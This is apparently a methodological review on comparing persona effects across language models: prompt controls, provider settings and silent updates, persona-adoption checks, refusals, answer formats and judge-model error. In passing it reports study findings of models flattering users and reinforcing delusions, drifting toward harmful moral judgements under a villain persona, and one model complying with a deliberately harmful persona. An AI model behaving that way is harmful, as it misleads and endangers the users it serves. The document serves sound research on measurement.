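Across five open models, unrelated choices shifted in 0 to 3.6% of 477 synthetic scenarios when the prompt stated a direction, and in 37.7 to 76.3% when it stated neutrality. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. They found it again with 160 newly written questions, of which 51 to 81% shifted under stated neutrality. The effect on risky choices stayed at full strength, so the models had not simply become less responsive to the persona.

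This complicates the advice to write missing attributes into both prompts. Doing so works when the attribute has a direction, partly because a strong stated preference pushes the choice so close to 0 or 100% that the risk persona can barely move it. But it can also weaken the intended effect. With one of the two directional statements, Qwen3-32B kept only 82% of its response to the risk persona.

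The gap can also distort the main result. Ren and colleagues described two funds with fixed returns, randomly assigned them colour labels, and told the model that the user had no colour preference. Switching the persona from low to high risk raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 0.950 when that fund had the vivid label, and by 0.695 when it had the muted one. These are averages, and the difference was large in three of the five models. Two of those three, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B, correctly reported at least 97% of the time that the user had no colour preference, so a check that the model had understood the persona would have missed the problem.

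These shifts may not be errors, since a bold person with no colour preference still has to pick a phone case and may well choose a bright one. Ren and colleagues define selectivity by what the prompt specifies, not by how people behave, so their results don't show whether the shifts are realistic. But whether or not they are realistic, the shifts confound a claim that risk tolerance *alone* changed the choices.

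The size of the gap also varies. When the unrelated choice was between equally saturated red and blue, two models hardly shifted, while two others shifted on more than four-fifths of the questions. Most of the evidence on stated neutrality comes from open models with up to 32 billion parameters, but the eight commercial models Ren and colleagues tested also shifted when the preference was unstated.

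No tested wording reliably fixed the problem. Paraphrasing the neutral statement failed, as did telling the model to keep unrelated preferences fixed. With detailed life stories, 40.5 to 71.1% of scenarios still shifted. Balancing the colour labels across runs cancelled the gap on average, but in four of the five models it left the estimated risk effect below 90% of its value without labels. It is better to leave out a colour label that has no purpose in the experiment.

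### A procedure

1. Fix the content that must stay the same. Put the task, the facts, the answer options and the output format into every prompt in the same order, and remove incidental names, colours and labels. If another attribute could affect the outcome and has a natural direction, state it in both prompts.

2. Choose the control to suit the claim. For an effect of one attribute, use its opposite value and a neutral line. If the persona runs to several paragraphs, add a passage of equal length, and read some of the control's answers before the main run. A few replies from the librarian would have been enough to show that it was not a neutral control in Opus.

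3. Write several wordings of each persona and each control before looking at any results, and have a second person check that they mean the same thing. Five is a workable start, although the standard deviation across five wordings is itself uncertain by about a third.

4. Run all the wordings in every model, on the same questions. Calculate the persona effect separately for each wording, then report the average, the standard deviation and how many wordings agree in direction. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of decisions on complaints written in the style of different personas, has a useful summary figure. It compares the distance between answers for different personas with the distance between answers for two paraphrases of one persona. If these are 0.12 and 0.08 (invented figures), the persona difference exceeds the wording difference by 50%.

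5. Add a few unrelated choices, and report how far they move with the persona alongside the intended effect.

6. Never change the model and the prompt together. If model A gets one wording and model B another, no analysis can separate the two causes. When a wording works badly in one model and needs replacing, run the new version in all of them. When a provider releases a new model version, run the old prompts on it before revising them.

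## Giving each model an equivalent persona treatment

The wording of a persona prompt is only part of the treatment, because each provider's software surrounds the prompt with its own formatting, instructions and settings. Two models given the same prompt may also adopt the persona to very different degrees. Either difference can change the measured persona effects, even if the models would behave alike once they had adopted the persona to the same degree.

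### What changes around the prompt

Researchers usually reach a commercial model through its API, which lets other programs send it requests. At least five things can differ between models, or for the same model on different dates.

| Source of difference | What the researcher can fix | What the researcher can only record |
|---|---|---|
| Placement of the persona | The role and order of each piece of text; with open models, the full formatted text | How a hosted service formats the text |
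| Provider's instructions and filters | The route to the model: the same host, and API or website | That hidden instructions and filters may apply |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p and maximum reply length, where the API accepts them | Defaults that the API does not expose |
| Reasoning effort | On or off, or a named level | The number of reasoning tokens each model uses |
| Updates | A dated version, or downloaded weights | The run dates and the version name that the API returns |

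Placement matters because software joins the system prompt and the messages into one text before the model processes them, separating them with special markers that differ between model families. Some formats have no separate place for a system prompt, so the software puts the system prompt at the start of the user's first message. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models a demographic fact about the user, such as their religion, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six models gave more biased descriptions of demographic groups when the fact was in the system prompt, and the gap was wider in larger models. The fact described the user rather than a character for the model to play, but a persona can also go in either position.

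The order of instructions can also matter. *PersonaFactory* (2026) added a persona's writing style to 200 conversations whose system prompts already contained a checkable instruction, such as an 80-word limit. Compliance was 86% without the style and 58% with the style placed after the instruction. It was 66% when the instruction came last, with an explicit statement that it took priority.

A system prompt is also rarely the only set of instructions. As Neumann and colleagues explain, OpenAI's published model specification ranks the company's instructions above developers', and developers' above users'. A researcher's persona prompt therefore competes with instructions that the researcher may be unable to read. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used 20-turn conversations about delusions and conspiracy theories to compare the ChatGPT website with the API versions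 that OpenAI provides for studying the website's behaviour. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions, and referred users to outside help one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 differed less, and in the opposite direction. Results from the API may therefore be poor evidence of what people see on the website, even for a model of the same name.

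The same model can also answer differently on different hosts. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. They also found that only one of seven hosting companies disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model, and precision can affect the answers.

Sampling settings are easier to control, but researchers often fix only some of them. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, all three models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 1.0, which means sampling wasn't restricted to the most probable tokens. The study used the API defaults for the random seed and maximum reply length. If one provider's default limit is shorter, it can cut off long replies from that model alone. The same temperature also produces different amounts of randomness in different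 models, as repeated ratings from DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed in Costa and colleagues' study. Using the same temperature is still reasonable, as long as the study also reports each model's run-to-run variation.

Reasoning effort can change the conclusion of an experiment. Kaplan's copies of Qwen3.5-9B, trained on medical advice, gave normal-looking answers with reasoning on until 90% of that advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. This was an experiment on training, so it doesn't show that reasoning hides persona effects. But it makes a comparison between a reasoning model and one without that ability, such as Llama 3.1 8B, hard to interpret unless the researcher also runs the reasoning model with reasoning off. Some providers offer only named levels of reasoning effort, and "low" in one model may involve far more reasoning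 than "low" in another.

### Updates behind an unchanged name

Providers can also replace the model behind a name during a study. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers' public documentation. All nine offered versioned names through their APIs, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently pointed to. Google says its auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable Gemini model, and Anthropic says its aliases change over time. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

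Kirgis and colleagues tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed. A researcher who had run the control prompt on the first date and the persona prompt on the second would have attributed the reversal to the persona.

A dated model name is safer, although no provider in Abraham and Bucknall's sample let outsiders verify that the model behind a name was the one described in its safety evaluation. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible case of a model changing under a dated name. In May 2026, GPT-4o's influence as an evaluator averaged 1.18 over eight runs of "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". In June, the same test gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper attributes this to a silent update, but this is a single case, and a fault in the test software could also have produced the zeros.

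Using downloaded weights prevents the model from being updated during the study. For hosted models, the best protection is to alternate persona and control runs within the same few days, so that an update affects both. Repeating some control questions at the end of the study gives a rough test of whether the model changed.

### Checking that the model took on the persona

Even when every setting is the same, one model may adopt the character while another may carry on as an assistant. A manipulation check tests whether the model took on the persona. Its questions have to differ from those that measure the outcome. If the same choices about risk are used for both, a model that plays a bold investor but chooses cautiously will look like one that ignored the prompt.

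*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a general check of this kind. It runs 30 test items on each combination of model, persona and method of inducing the persona. A judge model, GPT-4.1, assigns each reply to a category, and an item's score is the share of runs that fall in the target category. One item asks the model to step out of any character and say who it is. If the persona is Voldemort from Harry Potter, replying "I am Lord Voldemort" counts as holding the persona, while saying it is an AI doesn't.

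They combine some of the items into two scores from 0 to 1:

- Depth of adoption has five components: whether the model identifies as the character, whether it avoids calling itself an AI, whether it avoids describing the character as role-play, whether it resists pressure to drop the character, and whether the persona displaces the assistant.
- Value drift has six components, such as how much less often the model refuses harmful requests and how far its moral judgements move towards harmful ones.

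Berczi and colleagues induced personas with system prompts, with examples in the conversation and, in GPT-4.1 only, with fine-tuning. With all three methods, GPT-4.1 given the Voldemort persona gave the character's name when asked, but its scores differed widely between methods.

| Method | Depth of adoption | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that a marker in the prompt activates | 0.59 | 0.09 |
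| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The differences between models were just as large. With a system prompt, depth was 0.96 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.35 in Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude mostly answered the identity questions as an assistant and rarely refused them. If a researcher compared the two models' answers to other questions under this prompt, one model would be in character and the other largely out of it.

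The prompt "You are Lord Voldemort", with no instruction to stay in character, still produced a depth of 0.85 in GPT-4.1, but value drift was only 0.18, compared with 0.56 to 0.66 for four fuller wordings. No combination in the study had high drift with low depth, so adopting the identity may be necessary for values to change, but it is not sufficient.

Personascope has limits as a check for other studies. Value drift measures movement towards harm, so a persona of the physicist Marie Curie scored near zero however deeply the model adopted it. A study of risk tolerance would need its own items on attitudes to risk. Results also depend on how the question is worded. One rate of admitting to role-play fell from 0.95 with a leading question to 0.45 with an open one. Most combinations had only about eight samples per item, although the scores for Voldemort changed little when a second judge model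 rescored them.

### Naming oneself and holding the character's views

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) separate identity from worldview more directly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. To measure identity, they asked five questions five times each, covering details such as name, birthplace and occupation, and counted the replies that a judge model rated as embodying the persona. To measure worldview, they asked open questions, such as what the character would do as ruler of the world. The judge rated each of these replies from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character).

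With a system prompt, identity adoption was 100% but worldview averaged only 59. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per persona gave almost the same identity score, 98.4%, and raised worldview to 86.8. A check that asked only for the character's name would have rated the two methods as equal. (A worldview score of 59 does not mean that the model held 59% of the character's views, since the judge rated how in-character the whole reply was, which includes its style.)

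Even the higher score did not mean the model would defend the character's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues inserted a claim from the character's era as the model's own statement, such as that light waves travel through an invisible aether, and then objected that many experts disagree. The fine-tuned models defended such claims 14.2% of the time. They defended claims that were true both then and now 64.9% of the time, so they were not simply giving in to every objection. They often withdrew the era claims while still speaking as the character. A more intensive form of character training raised the defence rate for era beliefs to 62.3%.

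How fully a model must adopt a persona depends on what the study claims. A study of tone may only need the model to speak as the character. A simulation of what Darwin would have concluded from new evidence also needs the model to reason from Darwin's beliefs, and asking the model who it is can't show that it does.

### Whether the persona lasts

A persona can also change during a conversation, so a check at the start may not hold at the end. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* tested whether its sarcastic and cold personas lasted through all 100 turns. A judge model rated all 90,000 replies, including those from default runs, on five 7-point scales. The researchers then measured how far each persona was from the same model's default on its relevant scales: harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness for the sarcastic persona, and empathy and human-likeness for the cold one.

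| Model | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

Sarcasm faded sharply in DeepSeek and GPT but hardly at all in Gemini, while coldness faded moderately in all three. Gemini's sarcastic persona was about 1 point further from its default than GPT's was in the early turns, and 2.5 points further in the late turns. A study that reported only one of these gaps would give a poor picture of how the models differ.

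Some of the fading may come from the researchers' use of a sliding window, which drops older messages from a long conversation and so may have removed earlier examples of the model's own style. Both personas also faded about twice as fast in conversations on finance, medicine and mental health as in those on entertainment. A researcher should therefore repeat the check at the point in the conversation where they measure the outcome, ideally in a copy of the conversation so that the check doesn't influence later answers.

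The same study tested a deliberately harmful persona 100 times on each model. Every time, DeepSeek's service returned a block or an error, GPT refused or overrode the persona, and Gemini complied. DeepSeek's result may not reflect the model's behavior, because the block came from the surrounding service.

### When the model recognises the experiment

Many persona studies borrow tasks from psychology, and models' training data includes descriptions of the famous tasks. If one model recognises the task and another doesn't, the same prompt gives the first model extra information about how people are supposed to respond.

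Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with several classic experiments, five of which make up the main results. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. The task was either the textbook version or a disguised version with the same structure and invented content. Bose ran each of these four combinations with no persona, an agreeable persona ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") and a disagreeable one. The released data contain 41,904 trials.

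The clearest results come from the Asch experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. With no persona and no mention of the experiment, all three models ignored the group almost every time. When the prompt named the experiment, the two Llama models still almost never followed the group, but gpt-oss-120B followed it on 83.3% of textbook trials, often after stating the correct answer.

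Recognizing the experiment can distort a comparison of persona effects, as the results for the agreeable persona show. The prompt named the experiment in every row below, and the last column shows how much adding the persona changed the rate of following the group.

| Model and task | No persona | Agreeable persona | Persona effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, textbook | 0.4% | 46.2% | 45.8 points |
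| Llama 3.3 70B, disguised | 0.0% | 3.8% | 3.8 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, textbook | 83.3% | 96.7% | 13.4 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, disguised | 39.2% | 85.8% | 46.6 points |

On the textbook task, the persona seems to affect Llama more than three times as much as gpt-oss. On the disguised task, it affects gpt-oss about twelve times as much as Llama. A ceiling effect explains part of this reversal, since gpt-oss could rise only 16.7 points on the textbook task. It doesn't explain why the persona's effect on Llama fell from 45.8 to 3.8 points, which fits Bose's reading that Llama was recalling the specific experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the disguised task was also harder for the Llama models, which had error rates of up to 10% on it without any group pressure.

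Naming the experiment affected only some results. Bose ran the other four experiments only on gpt-oss. In that model, naming the experiment produced a strong framing effect (a preference for the safe option that depends on whether the outcomes are described as gains or losses), and the disagreeable persona reversed that effect. Naming it made almost no difference to anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, and no condition produced a sunk-cost effect.

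The named condition may work more as an instruction than as a test of recognition. Bose did not try a wrong name, which would show whether the model follows the label or recognizes the task. The personas have a similar problem, because "values group harmony highly" is close to an instruction to agree with the group. Even so, a researcher who borrows a famous task should leave out its name and include a disguised version. If the persona effect appears only in the textbook version, recall is a likely explanation.

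### Same text or equal adoption

Because of these differences, how the same text affects each model is a separate question from how the persona affects them when both have adopted it to the same degree.

Someone choosing a model for a fixed prompt needs to answer the first question, which means counting every run, including those in which the model ignored the persona. Intention-to-treat analyses of clinical trials likewise count patients who never took the drug. The librarian experiment answers this question but not the second. Salomon and colleagues point out that a stronger tendency to role-play and a higher priority for persona instructions would each predict the larger effect in Claude Opus 4.8, but they measured neither.

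Dropping the runs that fail the manipulation check could bias the answer to the second question, because the remaining runs are unlikely to be a random sample. In the Voldemort test, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified as the character in 43% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 95%, so this would discard more than half of Claude's runs and very few of GPT-4.1's.

An invented example shows the bias. Half the questions in a study are about small bets and half are about life savings. With the control prompt, model B takes the risky option on 60% of the small bets and 20% of the questions about savings, an average of 40%. Suppose the persona has no effect on these choices, but model B stays in character on 90% of the small bets and 30% of the questions about savings. Small bets then make up three-quarters of the runs that pass the check, which raises the rate of risky choices to 50%. The researcher would report a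 10-point persona effect that doesn't exist. If model A stays in character throughout, its estimate is correctly zero, and the persona appears to affect the two models differently.

Comparing persona and control on each question separately would remove this bias, but not any bias that arises when adoption varies between runs of the same question. A reply that happens to start boldly may be more likely both to pass the check and to end in a risky choice. Refusals can filter the data in a similar way.

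Another option is to keep every run and scale the result:

effect of adoption = (persona average − control average) / (adoption rate with persona − adoption rate with control).

If the prompt raises risky choices by 6 points and persona adoption from 0 to 40%, the estimated effect of adoption is 15 points (6 / 0.4) among the runs in which the prompt produced adoption. This estimate assumes that the prompt affects answers only through adoption. Persona prompts often violate this assumption because their text can act as a direct instruction, or its length alone can change the answers. The estimates for two models may also describe different kinds of runs.

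### Varying the strength of the persona

A better design gives every model the same persona at several strengths chosen in advance. The researcher measures both persona adoption and the outcome at each strength, and keeps all the runs. The figures below are invented.

| Persona strength | Model A, adoption | Model A, effect | Model B, adoption | Model B, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 40% | 5 points | 15% | 2 points |
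| One sentence | 70% | 9 points | 40% | 5 points |
| Full description | 90% | 12 points | 70% | 9 points |

In each row, the same text has a larger effect in model A. But the effect is 5 points in both models at 40% adoption and 9 points in both at 70%. The models differ in how readily they adopt the persona, and there is no sign that they behave differently once they have adopted it. If the researcher had tested only the full description, they could not have told whether the models differed in adoption or in behavior after adoption.

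Existing studies already contain parts of this design. Sturgeon and colleagues placed between 0 and 32 biographical facts in the conversation and found that adoption rose with the number of facts. They also ran an equal-length control with neutral facts. Kaplan varied the share of harmful training data to see how the measured shift responds to a known dose. Weaker treatments are also useful when a persona overwhelms the task. In Bose's experiment on returning favours, the personas left no room for a favour to affect compliance. The agreeable persona complied with a request 100% of the time and the disagreeable one about 0%, whether or not anyone had done the model a favour first.

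The researcher still sets only the strength of the prompt, not the level of adoption, so a comparison at equal adoption is only as reliable as the adoption score. For the Voldemort persona, replacing the bare name with the original full prompt raised depth only from 0.85 to 0.99 but more than tripled value drift. Two models matched on depth could therefore differ widely in how far they had adopted the character's values, so the researcher should match them on the aspect of the persona that the claim is about.

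The models' ranges of adoption also have to overlap. If the fullest description produces less adoption in one model than the bare name does in another, there is no point in the data where the two adopt the persona equally. The researcher can then report how each model responds to the same text, but cannot say how the two would compare when both are in character.

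## Handling refusals, answer formats and judge models

Two models with the same leanings can get different scores. One may refuse more questions, state its choice in a paragraph when the scoring program looks for a letter, or write in a style that the judge model rates more highly. A table of final scores doesn't show these differences, which all arise after the model has received the persona.

### Unanswered questions

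Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires with 157 items in total, five times in Chinese and five times in English. The models answered as AI systems, without playing a character, under a fixed set of instructions. Of the 14,130 questions asked, 13.32% ended without a valid answer.

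The share of items left unanswered ranged from 1.94% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.81% in DeepSeek-V3.2. Even related models could differ widely: the full-size Gemini 2.5 Flash left 16.84% unanswered. Every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese (17.16% against 9.48% overall), and the gap was widest in Kimi-K2 (34.06% against 6.45%).

These figures combine refusals with replies that the item doesn't apply to an AI, empty replies and replies that Shao and colleagues' program couldn't read. They also capped replies at 32 tokens, so a model that explains before answering could be cut off before it gives an answer. But they asked up to five times and kept the first valid answer, so the published rates understate how often the models declined at first. For example, a model that declines an item 80% of the time would fail all five attempts only 33% of the time, if the attempts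 are independent.

Which items went unanswered varied by model and by topic. A classifier given only the pattern of unanswered items identified the right model 67 to 78% of the time, against 11% by chance. Models left items about extraversion and emotional stability unanswered in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, and items about dominance or moral disengagement in fewer than 3.4%. Shao and colleagues average whatever items remain, so two models' extraversion scores can be based on different questions. The same problem could affect comparisons between persona and control within one model. A character with a biography gives the model some basis for answering an item about making friends, and the control prompt may not.

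### Dropping refusals and bounding them

Dropping unanswered questions can reverse the ranking of two models. In this invented example, two models with a sarcastic persona each receive 60 everyday messages and 40 from upset users.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic replies to 60 everyday messages | 42 | 36 |
| Sarcastic replies to 40 upset users | 8 | refuses all 40 |
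| Score with refusals dropped | 50% | 60% |
| Score on the 60 messages both answered | 70% | 60% |

Model A is more sarcastic than model B on the messages that both answered. Dropping refusals gives model B the higher average, but only because it refused the messages on which sarcasm is rare.

Restricting the comparison to shared questions gives the right order for everyday messages but leaves out upset users. To compare the models on all 100 messages, the researcher can calculate bounds by counting every refusal first as not sarcastic and then as sarcastic. This puts Model B's score between 36% and 76%. Model A's 50% falls inside that range, so the researcher can't tell from these data which model is more sarcastic overall.

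For yes-or-no outcomes the general rule is short. If s is the share of all questions with a "yes" and u is the share unanswered, the score lies between s and s + u. Writing p for persona and c for control, the persona effect lies between

s(p) − s(c) − u(c) and s(p) + u(p) − s(c).

The bounds are u(p) + u(c) apart, where u is the share of questions left unanswered in each condition. If a model left 1.94% unanswered in both conditions, the bounds would be about 4 points apart. At 37.81%, they would be about 76 points apart, too wide for almost any claim. For a difference between two models' persona effects, the distance between the bounds is the sum of all four unanswered rates. On a 1-to-5 scale, the researcher fills in the missing answers with 1s and then with 5s to get the bounds. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty.

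Unreadable answers can leave a result uncertain or make no difference to its direction, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) contains an example of each. It compares questions sent directly to a model with questions sent through scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra instructions, tools or several calls. It reports the multiple-choice results twice, once counting unreadable answers as unsafe and once dropping them. Under a scaffold called ReAct, which lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, Gemini 3 Pro's safety score fell by 1.6 points on the first count and rose by 0.6 on the second. Bounds calculated from the published rates, covering anything the unreadable answers could have contained, run from −2.7 to +1.7 points, so the direction of the change is unknown. For Claude Opus 4.6 under a different scaffold, the bounds are −15.0 to −9.0 points, so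 unreadable answers can't explain the drop.

Bounds treat a refusal as a missing answer. That makes sense for a reply that was cut off, but a model that reliably declines to be sarcastic to an upset user may have no other answer to recover. The refusal is its response to the persona, and researchers studying what users would experience should count it that way.

### Multiple-choice and open answers

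Gringras's main study uses 60,112 scored answers from six models on four benchmarks. The benchmarks test social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and whether models refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and a rule that scores within 2 points of each other count as equivalent, and later added the sycophancy questions and the sixth model.

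Direct questions gave an average safety score of 75.9%. ReAct and a scaffold in which a second call criticises the first answer each lowered it by 0.8 points, which is within the margin. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a last call combines the results.

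Much of this apparent loss of safety may come from a change of format. Gringras traced 150 questions through map-reduce and found that 75 had lettered answer options at the start, but only 8 of the 423 inputs to the answering calls did. Multiple-choice questions had become open-ended before the model answered them. Restoring the options recovered 40 to 91% of the loss in four models and none of it in Llama 4. The fix also added an instruction to consider the options, so its effect isn't due to format alone.

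A separate experiment measured the format gap directly by having five models answer 220 questions in both formats. Gringras fixed the design in advance but did not preregister it. Open answers scored 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on misconceptions and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, though the sycophancy gap depended heavily on the model. They scored 9.2 points lower on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

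| Share of non-sycophantic answers | Multiple choice | Open answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 2.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 32.9 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 16.4 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 31.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 14.3 points |

GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points in one format and trails it by 15 in the other. Each gap is based on only 70 questions and is about two standard errors from zero, but the 30-point change between formats is harder to explain by chance. One possible reason is that multiple choice shows the model the flattering answer, while an open question requires it to think of one.

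Gringras also scored the two formats differently. A program extracted the letter from multiple-choice answers, and a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the open ones. A lenient judge would widen the gap between the formats even if the models' opinions stayed the same. The experiment measures the combined effect of format and scoring, so it can't separate the two causes.

If a format adds the same number of points to the persona and control scores, it doesn't change the persona effect. Gringras tested no personas, so these data don't show how often that happens. The gaps range from 2.9 to 32.9 points between models, which is a reason not to assume that it does. A persona that makes a model more talkative or more evasive could easily change how it handles a list of options.

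### One scaffold, opposite movements

In the main study, map-reduce had opposite effects on two models answering the same sycophancy questions. Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% when asked directly to 32.2% under map-reduce. Llama 4's rate rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over the five models with data rose by 0.4 points, which doesn't reflect either change.

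The two models started 38 points apart and ended 2.4 apart. This looks more like a procedure that weakens whatever tendency each model had than like one model becoming less principled and the other more so. Llama 4's score also started near the minimum, so it could hardly have fallen.

The sycophancy questions describe a user who holds certain opinions, and map-reduce sometimes carried those details into the sub-questions. This happened in about half of Opus's cases and a quarter of Llama 4's. Across all five models, final answers were sycophantic more often when the details carried over (74.6%) than when they didn't (60.3%). Gringras noticed this pattern afterwards, and it doesn't show that the details caused the sycophancy. It is still a good reason to check which calls receive the persona text when running a persona through a scaffold.

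Gringras also estimated how far a model's average safety score reflects a stable difference between models, as opposed to the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the study. The measure is the generalizability coefficient,

G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(error)],

where σ²(model) is the variance of the models' true averages and σ²(error) is the variance that the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds to the measured ones. A G of 1 would mean that another set of benchmarks and scaffolds would put the models in the same positions, and a G of 0 that the average says nothing about where they would land.

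The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. It is tempting to quote the 0.251 as proof that an average safety score is worthless, but the interval also includes values that most psychologists would call good. With five models in the calculation, the data can't distinguish a useless average from a reliable one. That is reason enough not to base a decision on it. (Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus, the map-reduce effect shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear.)

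### Scoring programs that misread replies

An earlier version of Gringras's paper used keywords to detect refusals. The current version uses Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and the change altered four of five exploratory findings. A 14.2-point fall in DeepSeek's score on borderline requests became a 3.6-point rise, and a 28.6-point fall in one measure of agreement disappeared. The apparent rate of harmful content leaking into intermediate calls dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%, and a distinction between three types of safety behaviour only partly held. The fifth finding, that unnecessary refusals fell under map-reduce, changed little, from a fall of 15.3 points with keywords to 13.7 with the judge.

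The keyword method fails here because a long reply can contain reasoning about a request, include every suspicious word and still be a refusal. Its agreement with the judge was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge is better supported, but its labels aren't ground truth either. On the same benchmark, its kappa was 0.86 with Opus 4.6 but only 0.49 with GPT-5.2, the latter measured on about 50 replies that were skewed towards long ones.

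Scoring programs can misread multiple-choice answers. In one side experiment, the program fell back on any single capital letter in the reply. When a reply began "I can determine that", it recorded the pronoun "I" as the chosen option. Fixing this error reduced the gap between two agent frameworks from 48 points to 15. In the main study, Llama 4 often reasoned aloud before answering, so Gringras scored the last valid letter in each reply instead of the first. On one set of bias questions, that rule raised Llama 4's accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0% and did not materially change the other models' results.

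Persona studies are unusually exposed to this kind of error. A character speaks in the first person, tells stories and digresses before answering, while an assistant under a control prompt may give only the answer letter. A fault like the one with "I" would therefore affect the persona condition much more than the control and look like a persona effect. Gringras found both main bugs by reading raw replies. Rerunning the analysis with many different statistical choices had not revealed the first one.

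### Why more questions don't correct a judge

A judge model adds error that a larger question set can't remove. The sum of terms that *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* uses for a score includes one for the judge and one for each pairing of judge and question, since a judge can be strict on one question and lenient on another. Leaving out the prompt and temperature terms, the variance of the average score over N questions, M judges and R repeats is

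σ²(question)/N + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(question × judge)/(N·M) + σ²(noise)/(N·M·R).

Every term except the judge's is divided by N, the number of questions, so a judge that is 5 points too lenient on average is still 5 points too lenient after 10,000 questions. As an invented example of how quickly the judge's error comes to dominate, suppose scores run from 0 to 100, with standard deviations of 40 points across questions, 5 across judges and 20 for the pairing of question and judge, and no other noise.

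| Questions | Judges | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 3 | 5.1 points |

Using three judges on 100 questions gives about as precise an estimate as using one judge on 10,000. Data from one judge can't show how much judges differ, just as data from one persona wording can't show how much wordings differ. With one judge and 1,000 questions, the spread across questions would suggest a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 5.2.

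With a single judge model, adding questions narrows the interval around the result that judge gives. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, nominal 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the average over three judges and five prompts only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. Because the target was itself an average of judges' results, the 78% doesn't measure whether the judges were right.

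In the paper's safety example, three judges scored 141 replies from four models to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Judge choice accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the pairing of judge and item for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. Most replies were plainly safe, and the judges disagreed mainly on the 6% that were borderline. Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges vary in general, but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge was left out.

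*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) found a similar problem in a much larger comparison on quite different material. Seven models from different developers scored the question-and-answer parts of 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment, integrity and political risk. All seven received the same definitions, scales and texts, and ran at temperature 0. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between texts that the models agreed on. Another 33.4% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the remaining 32.2% came from differences between models that varied from text to text.

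Results for individual measures varied widely around the average. Differences between texts accounted for 74% of the variation in sentiment and 13% in integrity. In one call, the managers of an electronics retailer discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the political risk at 0.75 based on that passage, while Alibaba's model mentioned the same passage and scored the risk at 0.

The models disagreed even when a measure was precisely defined. For one measure, Boustanifar and Mansouri told the models to count specific items, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the number of words. The share from the texts fell to 4%. The median count ranged from 12 to 100 depending on the model, and the models mostly made up the word totals. Using the true word count raised the average correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. Any counting is better done with ordinary code. The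 models' stated confidence did not help either, as agreement was slightly lower when both models in a pair reported high confidence.

Boustanifar and Mansouri chose inexpensive models from late 2025 and found that newer frontier models disagreed less, but still substantially. The same score may also mean different things for different scored models, but that problem concerns the choice of scale.

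### What cancels in a persona effect

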